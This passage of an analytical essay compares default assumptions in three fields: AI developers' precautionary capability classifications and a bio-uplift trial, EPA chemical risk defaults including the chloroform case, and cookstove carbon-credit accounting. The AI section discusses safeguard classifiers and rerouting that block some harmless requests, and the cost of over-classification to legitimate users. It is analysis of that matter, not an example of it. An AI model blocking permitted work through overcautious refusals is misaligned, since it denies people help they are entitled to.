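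Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial shows no clear uplift, but the interval includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling. If two more people in the AI group had completed the tasks, that group would have had the higher rate.

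The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The tasks proved much harder than expected, so the trial lost most of its ability to detect an effect. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

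In the formula above, these chances are values of d. The calculation uses only the fact that the difference wasn't significant, not its size. If doubling the odds is enough to make a model dangerous, the trial's negative result lowers p from 2% to 1.4%, and the safeguards are still worth keeping. If it takes a tripling, p falls to 0.6% and the developer could remove them. Whether the result justifies removing the safeguards therefore depends on how much uplift counts as dangerous, which a trial can't determine.

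After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. An analysis chosen after the fact deserves less trust than a planned one, though other versions of the model gave similar pooled estimates. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In cell culture, its members succeeded more often (69% against 55%) and about six days sooner.

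An uplift of 1.4 in the laboratory is well below the 2.53 that Anthropic found on paper. Even the top of the range, 2.62, is below Anthropic's acceptable limit of 2.8. This might suggest that Anthropic overclassified Opus 4, but Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A more skilled user might have got more out of the same models. But the trial also made some things easier than an attacker would find them, by supplying an equipped laboratory and all the materials.

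Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the company's 2024 laboratory pilot, in which eight people showed no sign of uplift. It also reports that Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Those two organisations funded the trial by Hong and colleagues, so it is probably the same study. The trial's laboratory work ended in August 2025 and the paper came out in February 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already releasing newer models. A trial that takes this long can correct the assumptions behind a classification, but its results will rarely arrive in time to lift the classification of a current model.

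### Fixed margins for weak elicitation

A developer's testers may also miss capabilities that users later find with better methods. Developers can allow for this by adding a fixed margin. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required the company to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. It also required tests every three months to catch gains from further training and new tools. A revision in October 2024 kept the factor of four but lengthened the three months to six.

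These were default values in the strict sense. They applied to every model and stood in for how much more dangerous a model could become between two tests, which nobody had measured. Outsiders could easily check them, because the dates alone show whether a test is late. But ability doesn't grow at a steady rate. A new way of using a model can add more in a week than the previous six months did, and the ARC-AGI-3 results for Astra show how much the effect of one setting can depend on another.

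Anthropic applies the same kind of margin to scores by setting separate rule-out and rule-in thresholds, such as 50% and 80% on the virology tasks. A model that scores between the two might cross the upper threshold with better prompting, so Anthropic investigates further.

Developers have since put more work into eliciting each model's abilities directly. Anthropic tested versions of Opus 4 that did not refuse requests, gave the model specialised tools and rewrote prompts after studying its failures. OpenAI used similar methods on ChatGPT agent and described the resulting scores as a lower bound, because more prompting or training could reveal more ability. But a lower bound doesn't show how far the true ability lies above it, which a numerical margin was at least meant to estimate.

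Anthropic rewrote its policy again in February 2026. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk chapter in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on all its models and must discuss how any "significantly more capable" new model affects the previous report. An overall assessment can include evidence that a fixed interval ignores. It also gives the company more room for judgement and gives outsiders fewer grounds for saying that the company broke its own rule.

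### Precautions quoted as findings

When people repeat the claim "we are treating this model as High", they often turn it into "this model is High", which is a different claim. On the day OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it said in its announcement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks. The same day, chief executive Sam Altman called it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026).

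The press had shortened the claim about ChatGPT agent in much the same way. The headline of Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) states as fact what the article's first sentence gives as a possibility. NTI's *Risky Business*, from a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, more carefully described the classification as a belief that there is a risk, and welcomed it as a significant step. Even well-informed readers can find the distinction difficult. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked how Anthropic distinguishes a model that has reached ASL-3 from one it only treats as if it had.

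OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, and found one to be Critical in September. The seven months between those dates may not be how long AI took to go from High to Critical. Progress was faster than the dates suggest if GPT-5.3-Codex, the February model, was actually below High, and slower if an earlier model had already reached High without passing all three tests.

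A precautionary label is a conservative default in a decision about safeguards, because it commits the company to extra work. The same label can make the developer look good when it is quoted in a news story or a sales pitch, because it implies an ability that nobody has demonstrated.

### The costs of over-classification

The cost C in the decision rule falls partly on people doing legitimate work. Anthropic's ASL-3 protections include classifiers that monitor conversations with Opus 4 and block certain information about biological weapons. These classifiers use extra computing power and inevitably block some harmless requests. OpenAI rerouted risky-looking traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity, so a security engineer could get weaker help without having done anything wrong.

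Both companies reply that they have kept the burden small. Anthropic limited its classifiers to a narrow range of content and exempts vetted organisations from some of the blocking. It says it greatly reduced false alarms before launch. OpenAI wrote in *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, that it expected the rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic. It also created a programme that lets defenders keep full access by verifying their identity. These are the companies' own descriptions, and an outsider can't easily count the researchers who gave up after a refusal.

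They also argue that the alternative would be worse. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) conceded that the company could not say for sure whether ChatGPT agent enabled a novice to cause severe biological harm, but thought that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been deeply irresponsible. This argument restates the decision rule in words, and it is persuasive as long as C stays low.

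C is much higher at the Critical level. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks and warned that the safeguards would cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Checks on Astra can interrupt long tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's API stops.

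Inexpensive safeguards also give developers less reason to pay for a better test. Importers under the EU's carbon levy can save money by replacing a default with a verified measurement, but an AI developer whose precaution inconveniences few customers saves little by proving it unnecessary, and a trial with people is slow and expensive. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. The frameworks also don't specify in advance what evidence would be enough to lift a precaution, whereas chemical regulators try to do this for their defaults. Anthropic said only that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

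## Default assumptions in chemical risk assessment

Regulators of toxic chemicals have used default assumptions since the 1970s, and have argued for much of that time about what evidence should be enough to replace one. They need defaults because they rarely have good data on people. Testing a suspected carcinogen on people would be unethical, so researchers mostly test chemicals on rats and mice.

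Researchers also have to give animals high doses to make the effect large enough to detect. If a chemical causes cancer in one animal in 10,000 at everyday human doses, a group of 50 animals would develop an average of 0.005 extra cancers. A regulator setting a drinking water limit has to extrapolate from rats to people and from high doses to low ones, usually without an experiment that covers either step.

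*Notice of Availability of the Document Entitled Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005) contains the US Environmental Protection Agency's cancer guidelines, which include two defaults for applying animal results to people. The agency's scientists treat tumours in animals as relevant to people unless they have good evidence about how the chemical causes tumours. If they lack data on how the animal and humans process a swallowed chemical, they scale the daily dose by body weight to the power of ¾. A dose of 10 mg per kilogram of body weight in a 250-gram rat is then equivalent to about 2.4 mg/kg in a 70 kg person.

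To estimate cancer risk at low doses, EPA by default draws a straight line from the risk at a dose near the bottom of the range tested down to zero risk at zero dose. This implies that any dose above zero carries some risk of cancer. For most other kinds of harm, EPA assumes that a low enough dose has no appreciable risk.

These assumptions can lead to very different limits. Suppose that 10 mg/kg a day of an invented chemical, already converted to a human dose, causes tumours in an extra 10% of animals. On a straight line, the risk at a daily dose of d mg/kg is

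risk = 0.1 × d / 10

A regulator who accepts a risk of one in a million would set the limit at 0.0001 mg/kg a day. One who believes low doses are harmless might divide the 10 mg/kg a day by a safety margin of 100 and allow 0.1 mg/kg a day, a thousand times as much.

### The tenfold factors

The margin of 100 usually combines two factors of 10. Regulators take the highest dose at which animals show no harmful effect. They divide it by 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, and by 10 again because some people are more sensitive than others. For a no-effect dose of 10 mg/kg a day, the limit is

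10 / (10 × 10) = 0.1 mg/kg a day

Neither factor comes from observing the chemical in question. EPA may reduce either to 3 or 1, or add factors for other gaps in the data. It then multiplies these cautious factors together. In 2013, the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described such factors as EPA's main way of handling uncertainty when it considers only health.

The World Health Organization splits the species factor in two, so that a measurement can replace part of it. A factor of 4.0 covers toxicokinetics, meaning how the body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of the chemical. A factor of 2.5 covers toxicodynamics, meaning how strongly the tissues react to the amount that reaches them. Suppose researchers find that the same dose leaves 1.6 times as much of the chemical in people's blood as in the animals'. The species factor becomes 1.6 × 2.5 = 4, and the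 limit rises to

10 / (4 × 10) = 0.25 mg/kg a day

The limit is now two and a half times as high, although nobody has learned anything about the sensitivity of human tissue. The factor of 2.5 for that sensitivity is still a default, and so is the factor of 10 for differences between people.

How much a measurement changes the limit depends partly on how the regulator divided the original factor. EPA splits its species factor into two equal parts of about 3.2, so the same measurement of 1.6 would give a species factor of about 5.1 and a limit of about 0.2 instead of 0.25. A measurement can also lower the limit. If people had eight times as much of the chemical in their blood as the test animals, the species factor under the World Health Organization's split would be 20 and the limit would be 0.05, half the default.

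The National Academies' *Science and Decisions* (2009) describes two cases in which EPA replaced part of the default. In a draft assessment of the solvent 1,1,1-trichloroethane, EPA replaced one factor of 3 with computer models of how the chemical moves through the body, but kept the other because it had no data on tissue sensitivity. For boron, it used measurements of how fast the kidneys of pregnant rats and pregnant women clear the chemical, and how much kidney function varies among pregnant women. These data reduced the total factor from 100 to 66, which raised the limit by about half. The three outside reviewers supported using the new data, but a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, worried that EPA might give up important safety factors on a "scrap of evidence".

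Congress wrote one tenfold factor into law. Since 1996, EPA has had to apply it to pesticide limits to protect infants and children, unless it has enough evidence for a different value. In one set of 59 cases, EPA decided in 48 that it did not need the full factor. The count alone doesn't show whether EPA dropped the default too readily or whether the default served its purpose by making EPA examine the evidence on children.

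### Choosing defaults and departing from them

The idea of written defaults comes from *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report known in the field as the Red Book. A National Academies committee examined whether uniform guidelines for inferring risk would improve the work of federal agencies, and recommended that agencies adopt what it called inference guidelines, or principles for interpreting scientific data. The report defined a default option as the assumption that appeared to be "the best choice in the absence of data to the contrary".

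The committee accepted that the choice would have to rest partly on policy, because it could not be made on scientific grounds alone. The committee wanted agencies to choose in advance, for consistency and to prevent manipulation.

In *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a later committee of the National Academies agreed that EPA had been reasonable to adopt defaults. Without them, officials might choose a model based on whether regulating a substance was politically feasible. But EPA could depart from a default for a particular chemical, or change it for all chemicals, as knowledge improved. The committee wanted EPA to explain what evidence would justify a departure, because ad hoc exceptions would damage the credibility of its assessments.

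The committee's members couldn't agree on the test. Some favoured "plausible conservatism", under which EPA should ask whether an assumption is scientifically plausible and whether it tends to protect public health. Others thought scientific plausibility should decide. In an appendix to the report, supporters of plausible conservatism argued that it was prudent and scientifically justified to prefer overestimating a risk to underestimating it. They denied that giving up this preference would make an assessment value-neutral. They were right, because a regulator who weighs both errors equally is also judging how much each one matters. The committee left the decision to EPA.

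### Chloroform in drinking water

Four years later, EPA had to decide whether to keep a default that its own scientific findings contradicted. Water companies add chlorine to drinking water to kill microbes, and this leaves small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. EPA sets a health goal for each contaminant at a level where it expects no harm, with a margin of safety. The goal is not enforceable, but EPA must set an enforceable limit as close to it as feasible.

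In 1994, EPA proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in drinking water because it had no data pointing to a safe dose, and the straight-line default assumes that any dose carries some risk.

An expert panel that met under EPA's auspices then concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only above a certain range of doses. Chloroform appeared to cause cancer by killing cells, which the tissue then replaced with new ones, rather than by acting on DNA. A dose too low to damage the cells would not start this process. EPA agreed in March 1998 and calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion (ppb) based on cancer alone, with a thousandfold margin. Because chloroform can damage the liver at lower doses, EPA proposed 300 ppb.

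In December 1998, EPA nevertheless set the goal at zero. It called the science behind the threshold "well founded", but wanted to consult its Science Advisory Board before departing from a long-held policy, and could not do that before a legal deadline.

Two trade associations, the Chlorine Chemistry Council and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, challenged the decision. Their members could face higher bills for cleaning up polluted sites, because EPA had already used the straight-line assumption to set cleanup goals for chloroform as low as 6 ppb, where it calculated a cancer risk of one in a million. On that assumption, the risk at 300 ppb would be 50 in a million, whereas the threshold theory implied no cancer risk at that level.

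The associations argued that EPA had broken the Safe Drinking Water Act, which requires it to use the "best available" peer-reviewed science. They did not dispute the default itself. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled for them in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000), striking down the zero goal as arbitrary and beyond EPA's legal authority.

EPA had argued that a goal above zero would be a major change in policy. The court replied that only the result would change, because EPA's proposed guidelines already required it to drop the straight-line assumption when it had adequate evidence against it. The court also said EPA could not wait for its advisers, because better evidence might always arrive later and "available" did not mean "expected to be available at some future date".

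EPA was also reconsidering its assumption that drinking water accounts for 80% of a person's total exposure to chloroform. Lowering this to 20% would have cut the goal from 300 to 70 ppb. The D.C. Circuit accepted that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 ppb, but held that it could not justify zero, which was outside the range that EPA considered scientifically supported.

By then, EPA had stopped defending its decision. A draft report from the Science Advisory Board, released on the day of the oral argument, supported the threshold approach, and EPA asked the court to cancel the goal. After the ruling, EPA removed the zero from its regulations.

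The ruling is narrow. EPA had already accepted the evidence for a threshold, so the judges did not have to decide how strong such evidence must be to override a default when the agency doubts it. The threshold was also uncertain. The 2009 report *Science and Decisions* points out that EPA treated chloroform as having a threshold while acknowledging that it could not rule out damage to genes.

### Starting from the default or from the data

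Before 2005, EPA scientists had often begun with a default and asked whether they had sufficient reason to depart from it. In its 2005 guidelines, EPA directed them to begin by critically analyzing all the relevant information and to use a default only if information was missing or inadequate. The defaults were still meant to protect health, and EPA acknowledged that its estimates would be more likely to overstate a risk than to understate it. Where the data fitted both the default and a biologically based alternative, assessors were to report both results.

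EPA declined to list step-by-step criteria for using a default, calling this "neither possible nor desirable". Its *Summary Response to Public Comments* argued that the agency's new approach made it unnecessary to answer requests for criteria for moving away from defaults. This isn't convincing, because an assessor who begins with the data still has to decide whether they are good enough to use, and the criteria were meant to guide that decision.

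The 2009 committee made much the same objection and recommended a stricter test, under which EPA would replace a default only with an alternative that is "clearly superior", meaning its plausibility clearly exceeds the default's. The committee compared this with the legal standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It thought the test should be strict because EPA had put considerable work into choosing its defaults and because the defaults kept its assessments consistent.

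Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 60% chance that a chemical has a safe threshold and a 40% chance that the straight line is correct. An assessor looking for the best-supported assumption would choose the threshold. Under the 2009 proposal, however, 60% would hardly count as clearly superior, so EPA would keep regulating on the basis of the straight line. EPA would still publish the threshold estimate beside it, because the committee required only that a reported alternative be "comparably" plausible.

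The committee also worried about how much work starting from the data would take. For some chemicals, EPA might have to collect thousands of references, many of little use, and show that it had considered them all. Opponents could challenge a general assumption again every time EPA applied it to a new chemical. One member went further and objected to EPA's contrast between data and defaults. The member argued that research on many other chemicals supports the default even when nobody has studied how a particular chemical causes tumours in rats.

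EPA had already shown that it could write detailed criteria for overriding a default. Some chemicals cause kidney tumours in male rats through a build-up of a protein called α2µ-globulin. Before it treats these tumours as irrelevant to people, EPA requires evidence of more and larger protein droplets in the kidney cells, proof that the droplets contain this protein, and signs of the kidney damage that typically follows. It also requires data from female rats and from mice showing that only male rats get the tumours. A company that wants to override the default therefore knows which experiments to pay for.

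Criteria can still leave room for argument. EPA has eight criteria for deciding whether a chemical causes thyroid tumours in rodents by disrupting their hormones, and a chemical must meet the first five. But the guidance also calls for "enough information" to identify where the chemical acts, and the 2009 committee complained that researchers could not tell how much was enough.

### Too much caution or too little protection

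Critics of regulation argue that defaults exaggerate risks and remain in use after evidence contradicts them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said EPA's proposed revisions to the cancer guidelines kept several assumptions that had no scientific justification and that "dictate inflated risk estimates". The chloroform case supports the second criticism, because EPA set a goal of zero nine months after accepting the evidence against that goal.

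The evidence that defaults generally exaggerate risk is weaker. *Revising the Revisionists* (1989), a law-review article, questioned whether risk assessments were systematically too cautious and whether newer science would necessarily give more credible answers. The 2009 committee reported that estimates based on animals had generally agreed with those based on human studies. In several cases, the human data indicated that the animal-based estimate had not been cautious for the population as a whole. EPA thought that adding up its cautious estimates for the chemicals in a mixture overstated the total risk by a factor of two to five. None of this shows the error for a single chemical, which could be much larger in either direction.

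People who want stronger protection complain instead that arguments over the science can go on almost indefinitely while exposure continues. A summary of *Science and Decisions* describes risk assessment as "bogged down" by challenges to its timeliness and credibility. Strict criteria for overriding a default could shorten some disputes but prolong others if each side commissions new studies to show that the criteria are or are not met.

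The 2009 committee was also concerned about what it called missing defaults, assumptions that EPA makes without stating them. When EPA lacks the data to estimate how toxic a chemical is, its programmes for air, drinking water and hazardous waste generally treat the chemical as posing no risk worth regulating. For harm other than cancer, EPA declined to set a safe dose if the uncertainty factors would multiply to more than 3,000. A chemical with large gaps in its data could therefore get no limit, even though one with moderate gaps got a strict limit. A manufacturer could appear to eliminate a risk by replacing a well-studied chemical with an untested one.

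The committee wanted EPA to replace this favourable default with an explicit one. EPA would first assume that an untested chemical could fall anywhere in the range of toxicity found among tested chemicals, some of which are harmless. It would then narrow the range using the chemical's structure and the results of short-term tests. The committee warned that this method could overestimate the danger, since researchers may have chosen chemicals for long-term testing partly because they already looked toxic. It expected a full system to take about 10 to 20 years to develop.

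## Default factors in carbon accounting

Governments don't measure most of their countries' greenhouse gas emissions directly. They usually multiply the amount of an activity, such as burning petrol, by an **emission factor**, the amount of gas that one unit of the activity releases:

emissions = activity × emission factor

If drivers in a hypothetical country burn 1 million tonnes of petrol a year and each tonne releases 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the country reports emissions of 3.1 million tonnes. The amount of petrol comes from fuel sales statistics, and the emissions per tonne are often a default value. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, publishes default factors for countries that lack better data.

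### Three tiers of method

The IPCC's guidelines offer three tiers of methods for most sources of emissions. *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (Rypdal, Paciornik et al., 2006) describes Tier 1 as a method that every country should be able to use, combining readily available statistics with default factors. At Tier 2, a country typically replaces the default factors with national ones. Tier 3 requires detailed measurement or modelling.

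The higher tiers are generally more accurate but need more data, so the IPCC expects countries to use them mainly for **key categories**, the sources that significantly affect a country's total emissions, their trend or their uncertainty. If cars produce 30% of a country's emissions, a 10% error in their emission factor changes the national total by 3%. For a source that produces 0.1% of emissions, even a 50% error changes the total by only 0.05%.

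Goodwin, Paciornik and colleagues (2019) write in *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* that a country without the resources for a higher tier may still use Tier 1 for a key category, but should document why and prioritize improving that category. They also note that defaults for the same activity can differ in quality. A country that uses Tier 1 for road transport should assess carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide separately, because the default factors for the three gases are not equally uncertain.

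The IPCC asks that national inventories contain neither overestimates nor underestimates, as far as anyone can judge. A Tier 1 factor should therefore be a best guess, unlike EPA's defaults for toxic chemicals, which err towards caution. Carbon credits need more caution than inventories, because someone earns money for every tonne counted.

### How a cookstove earns credits

Roughly 2.4 billion people cook with solid fuels or kerosene. Cookstove projects supply households with stoves that burn less wood, and sell a carbon credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that the stoves are supposed to avoid. The buyer uses the credit to offset a tonne of its own emissions. If the stoves didn't avoid that tonne, nothing offsets the buyer's emissions.

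Most projects follow methods written by Gold Standard, a certification body, or by the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations crediting scheme. The methods differ in detail, but a simplified version of the calculation that Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya (2024) set out in *Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* is

credits = N · A · F · R · E

N is the number of stoves distributed, A the share of them in use, F the wood that each stove in use saves per year, and E the emission factor for wood. R is the share of the wood harvested unsustainably. R matters because a tree that grows back takes up the carbon again, so a project should earn credits only for saving wood that would not have regrown.

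A project could use default values for R, for E and for much of F. For the wood a household burned before it got the new stove, the methods offered a default of 0.4 to 0.5 tonnes per person per year. They also had a default for the old stove's efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that reaches the pot. If a household cooks the same meals as before, the share of its wood that a new stove saves is

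1 − (old efficiency / new efficiency)

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) used a default efficiency of 10% for an open wood fire. At that value, replacing the fire with a 30%-efficient stove saves two-thirds of the wood. In 2022, a CDM panel recommended a default of 15%, which reduces the calculated saving to half. The old default had therefore inflated the savings of such a stove by a third.

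Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate errors can add up to a large one. Suppose a project distributes 10,000 stoves, and that burning a tonne of wood releases 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In truth, 60% of the stoves are in use, each saves 1 tonne of wood a year, and 40% of the wood comes from unsustainable harvesting:

10,000 × 0.6 × 1 × 0.4 × 1.8 = 4,320 credits

The project overstates each of these three inputs by half, and enters 90%, 1.5 tonnes and 60%:

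10,000 × 0.9 × 1.5 × 0.6 × 1.8 = 14,580 credits

The result is too high by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, although none of the three inputs looks absurd. An input that was too low would have offset part of the error, but a developer who earns more from higher numbers has no reason to look for one.

### Recalculating 51 projects

Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recalculated the credits of 51 cookstove projects in 25 countries, which together accounted for 40% of all credits issued under the methods the researchers studied. Most were the largest projects under each method in the countries with the most credits, and the researchers added ten small and medium-sized projects at random. They included a project only if they could reproduce its own calculation exactly. They then replaced its inputs with values from published research and ran 10,000 simulations to account for uncertainty in several of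 those values.

The projects had generated 26.7 million credits. Using the researchers' inputs, they would have generated about 2.9 million, so the sample was over-credited 9.2 times (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 11.5). The average project was over-credited 27.6 times. That figure is higher because it weights every project equally, and a few projects with hardly any real savings can have very large ratios.

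The researchers also corrected one input at a time. A figure below 1 in the last column means the projects' values for that input produced too few credits.

| Input | Usual source of the projects' values | Over-crediting from this input alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wood harvested unsustainably | Default or a CDM calculation tool | 1.7 times |
| Wood needed to make a tonne of charcoal | Default or literature | 1.5 times |
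| Fuel used before and after | Default, literature, survey or test | 1.4 times |
| Share of stoves in use | Survey | 1.4 times |
| Share of meals cooked on the new stove | Survey or kitchen test | 1.4 times |
| Continued use of the old stove | Survey or kitchen test | 1.1 times |
| Extra cooking after getting a better stove | Often ignored | 1.0 times |
| Emission factors | Default or literature | 0.6 times |

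These figures multiply to only about 4.6. Each is an average over the whole sample, and corrections can interact within a project. The fuel saving, for example, is the difference between the wood a household burned before the project and the wood it burns now. If the household now burns 2 tonnes, correcting the earlier figure from 4 tonnes to 3 reduces that figure by a quarter but halves the saving.

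Default values explain only part of the over-crediting. The projects' surveys reported that 86% of stoves were in use and that 98% of meals were cooked on them, while the research literature suggests 58% and 52%. One CDM method's standard survey asked whether a household had used its new stove in the past week or month. A yes counted as full use for the crediting period of one or two years, with a discount if the household had also used its old stove. The interviewers worked for the project, and people tend to give the answers they think an interviewer wants to hear.

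A survey measures the particular households in a project, but a poor measurement can be worse than a conservative default value. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues recommend meters or fuel purchase records where projects have them. Otherwise, they would accept conservative defaults from the literature, which cost nothing to use and are less likely than a weak survey to lead to over-crediting.

The CDM had a conservative default of 30% for the largest source of over-crediting, the share of wood harvested unsustainably. But projects seldom used it, according to an information note from the UNFCCC, the UN climate body that oversees the CDM. Most chose one of two other options that gave much higher values. On average, the shares in the 51 projects were 3.0 times those in the research literature. A conservative default does little to prevent over-crediting if developers can choose another permitted method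 whenever it pays better. The developers also hired and paid the verifiers who checked their figures.

The default emission factors were often too low, which offset some of the other errors. An early international agreement ruled out CDM credits for reducing deforestation, so the CDM's cookstove methods calculated emissions as if households would otherwise have burned fossil fuels, which have lower emission factors than wood.

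Projects that metered fuel came closest to the researchers' estimates, with 1.5 times as many credits as estimated. The interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4, so it includes accurate crediting. The sample had only three such projects, all with pellet stoves. None had generated credits yet, so the researchers used the projects' forecasts. Metering fuel doesn't measure whether a forest grows back, so these projects still needed a value for R, and the value they used was still too high.

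### Objections and new defaults

Gold Standard (2024) said that the research was flawed, was out of line with the broader literature, and "did not find actual over-estimation". The last claim is correct in a narrow sense, because nobody went back to the households in the 51 projects to measure their savings. The researchers replaced one set of assumptions with another, and a project whose customers did use their stoves every day would have lost credits too. This is a good reason not to apply the ninefold figure to any single project, but a weaker defence of the credits as a group, because the projects' own figures came from surveys with a known bias and from defaults that the CDM's panel had since revised.

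Verra (2024), which runs another large credit registry, cited an open letter from academics and other experts raising concerns about an earlier version of the study. It also said it no longer registered projects relying solely on AMS-II.G, the CDM method that performed worst in the study. Firewood projects under that method were over-credited by a factor of 23.5, though the interval ran from 0 to 49.3. In Geibel, Leon and Landwehr's *Response to articles in the Guardian and other media* (2024), the project developer myclimate complained that the study had fundamental methodological shortcomings.

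Some critics focused more on the proposed remedy than on the estimate of over-crediting. Gill-Wiehl and colleagues want the credit market to fund only stoves that meet the World Health Organization's definition of clean, such as gas, electric or ethanol stoves. Roth, Masera and colleagues, in *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, welcomed the scrutiny but rejected that kind of solution. Both sides could be right, since a wood stove can help a poor household and still earn too many credits.

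The largest revision so far was to the default for the share of wood harvested unsustainably. An opinion piece, Quantum Commodity Intelligence's *Rethinking fNRB to improve cookstove carbon credit accuracy*, puts the CDM's old defaults at 80% to 90% and the new ones at 30% to 50%. The new values come from MoFuSS, a computer model of wood harvesting and regrowth. In June 2025, the CDM's board approved national defaults from the model and withdrew the tool that projects had used to calculate their own values. The Clean Cooking and Climate Consortium welcomed the decision. Gold Standard let the values in its existing projects expire at the end of that year. The ICVCM (2025), a body that sets quality criteria for carbon credits, had already accepted the model's values.

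Lowering a default reduces credits in proportion. In the invented project, correcting the share from 60% to 40% cuts the total from 14,580 credits to 9,720. That is still 2.25 times the correct figure, because the other two inputs are wrong.

Developers and some countries objected to the new values. One submission to the UNFCCC, *Default values for fraction of non-renewable biomass (fNRB)*, said that Myanmar's figure would fall from 61% to 30%, with "devastating consequences" for stove projects. This objection is about income and gives no reason to think that 61% was correct. Pakistan's case is stronger. Its default is now 8%, and *Review of Default fNRB Value for Pakistan* objects that the modellers used global datasets without national data or checks on the ground. Anyone may propose a different default by requesting a revision, according to slides the UNFCCC (2025) prepared for the board.

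Critics also object that a national default ignores changes over time and imported fuel. The Project Developer Forum points out that the share depends on the balance between harvesting and regrowth, but the calculation fixes it at the start. A large project that reduces demand for wood could change that balance. A national default can also be based on the wrong forest if a city burns charcoal from a neighbouring country. A CDM panel recommended a weighted average for countries that import more than 20% of their woodfuel, but Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, found that the draft rules for the CDM's successor did too little to account for imports.

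That successor, a crediting mechanism under Article 6.4 of the Paris Agreement, adopted its own tool for the share in May 2026. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 authority adopts new clean cooking fNRB tool* (2026) reports that the mechanism's supervisory body also asked for more detailed values within countries. As an interim measure, the UNFCCC gives every default in the tool an uncertainty of plus or minus 30%, so a default of 40% represents a true value anywhere between 28% and 52%.

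### Projected and metered savings in Michigan

The cookstove researchers had to compare the projects' figures with studies of other households. A randomised study of home weatherisation in Michigan allowed a more direct comparison. Weatherisation reduces the energy a home needs by adding insulation and sealing draughts. The US government pays for it in low-income homes through the Weatherization Assistance Program, and engineering models project how much energy the work will save.

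The working paper *Do Energy Efficiency Investments Deliver?* (Fowlie, Greenstone and Wolfram, 2015) found that the savings projected by a model were roughly 2.5 times the actual savings. The efficiency investments cost about twice as much as the energy they saved was worth. Even including wider benefits to society, the average return was about −9.5% a year.

The researchers checked whether people with better insulated homes had turned up the heating, which could have explained the result. They found no evidence of significantly higher indoor temperatures.

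The 2.5 figure describes an error in model projections, not in a published table of defaults. A projection for a particular house is an estimate, even if its model contains standard assumptions. But the figure shows how much a calculation can differ from meter readings when nobody compares the two, even in a programme whose models were supposed to account for the building.

### Marked-up defaults in the EU's border levy

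A cookstove developer gains from a high number, but an importer who pays the EU's carbon border levy gains from a low one. So a conservative default is low for a carbon credit and high for the levy.

The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2621* (2025) explains why the levy's defaults include a mark-up on the exporting country's average. A country's average understates the emissions of its dirtier plants, so importers who bought from those plants could use a default set at that average to declare less than the plants had emitted. The Commission didn't have good enough data on individual plants outside the EU to work out how far they differ from their national averages, so it based the mark-up on the differences among plants inside the EU. The mark-up is therefore a kind of default value too.

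The defaults apply from 1 January 2026. For several products, the mark-up is 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028 (S&P Global, 2025). The mark-up for fertilisers is only 1% in the first years, which the Commission justified as a way to avoid price increases (S&P Global, 2025). The gradual increase for other goods gives more firms time to start verifying plants' actual emissions.

Suppose steel plants in an exporting country emit an average of 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. With the mark-up, the default is 2.2 tonnes in 2026 and 2.6 tonnes from 2028.

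| Plant's actual emissions (tonnes) | Reduction from verifying in 2026 (tonnes) | Reduction from verifying in 2028 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 2.3 | None, the default is lower | 0.3 |
| 3.0 | None, the default is lower | None, the default is lower |

The higher mark-up gives the importer in the second row a reason to verify, but the importer in the third row still does better by using the default. The Commission wants to ensure that defaults don't understate emissions, but a default with a 30% mark-up still understates those of a plant that emits 50% more than average.

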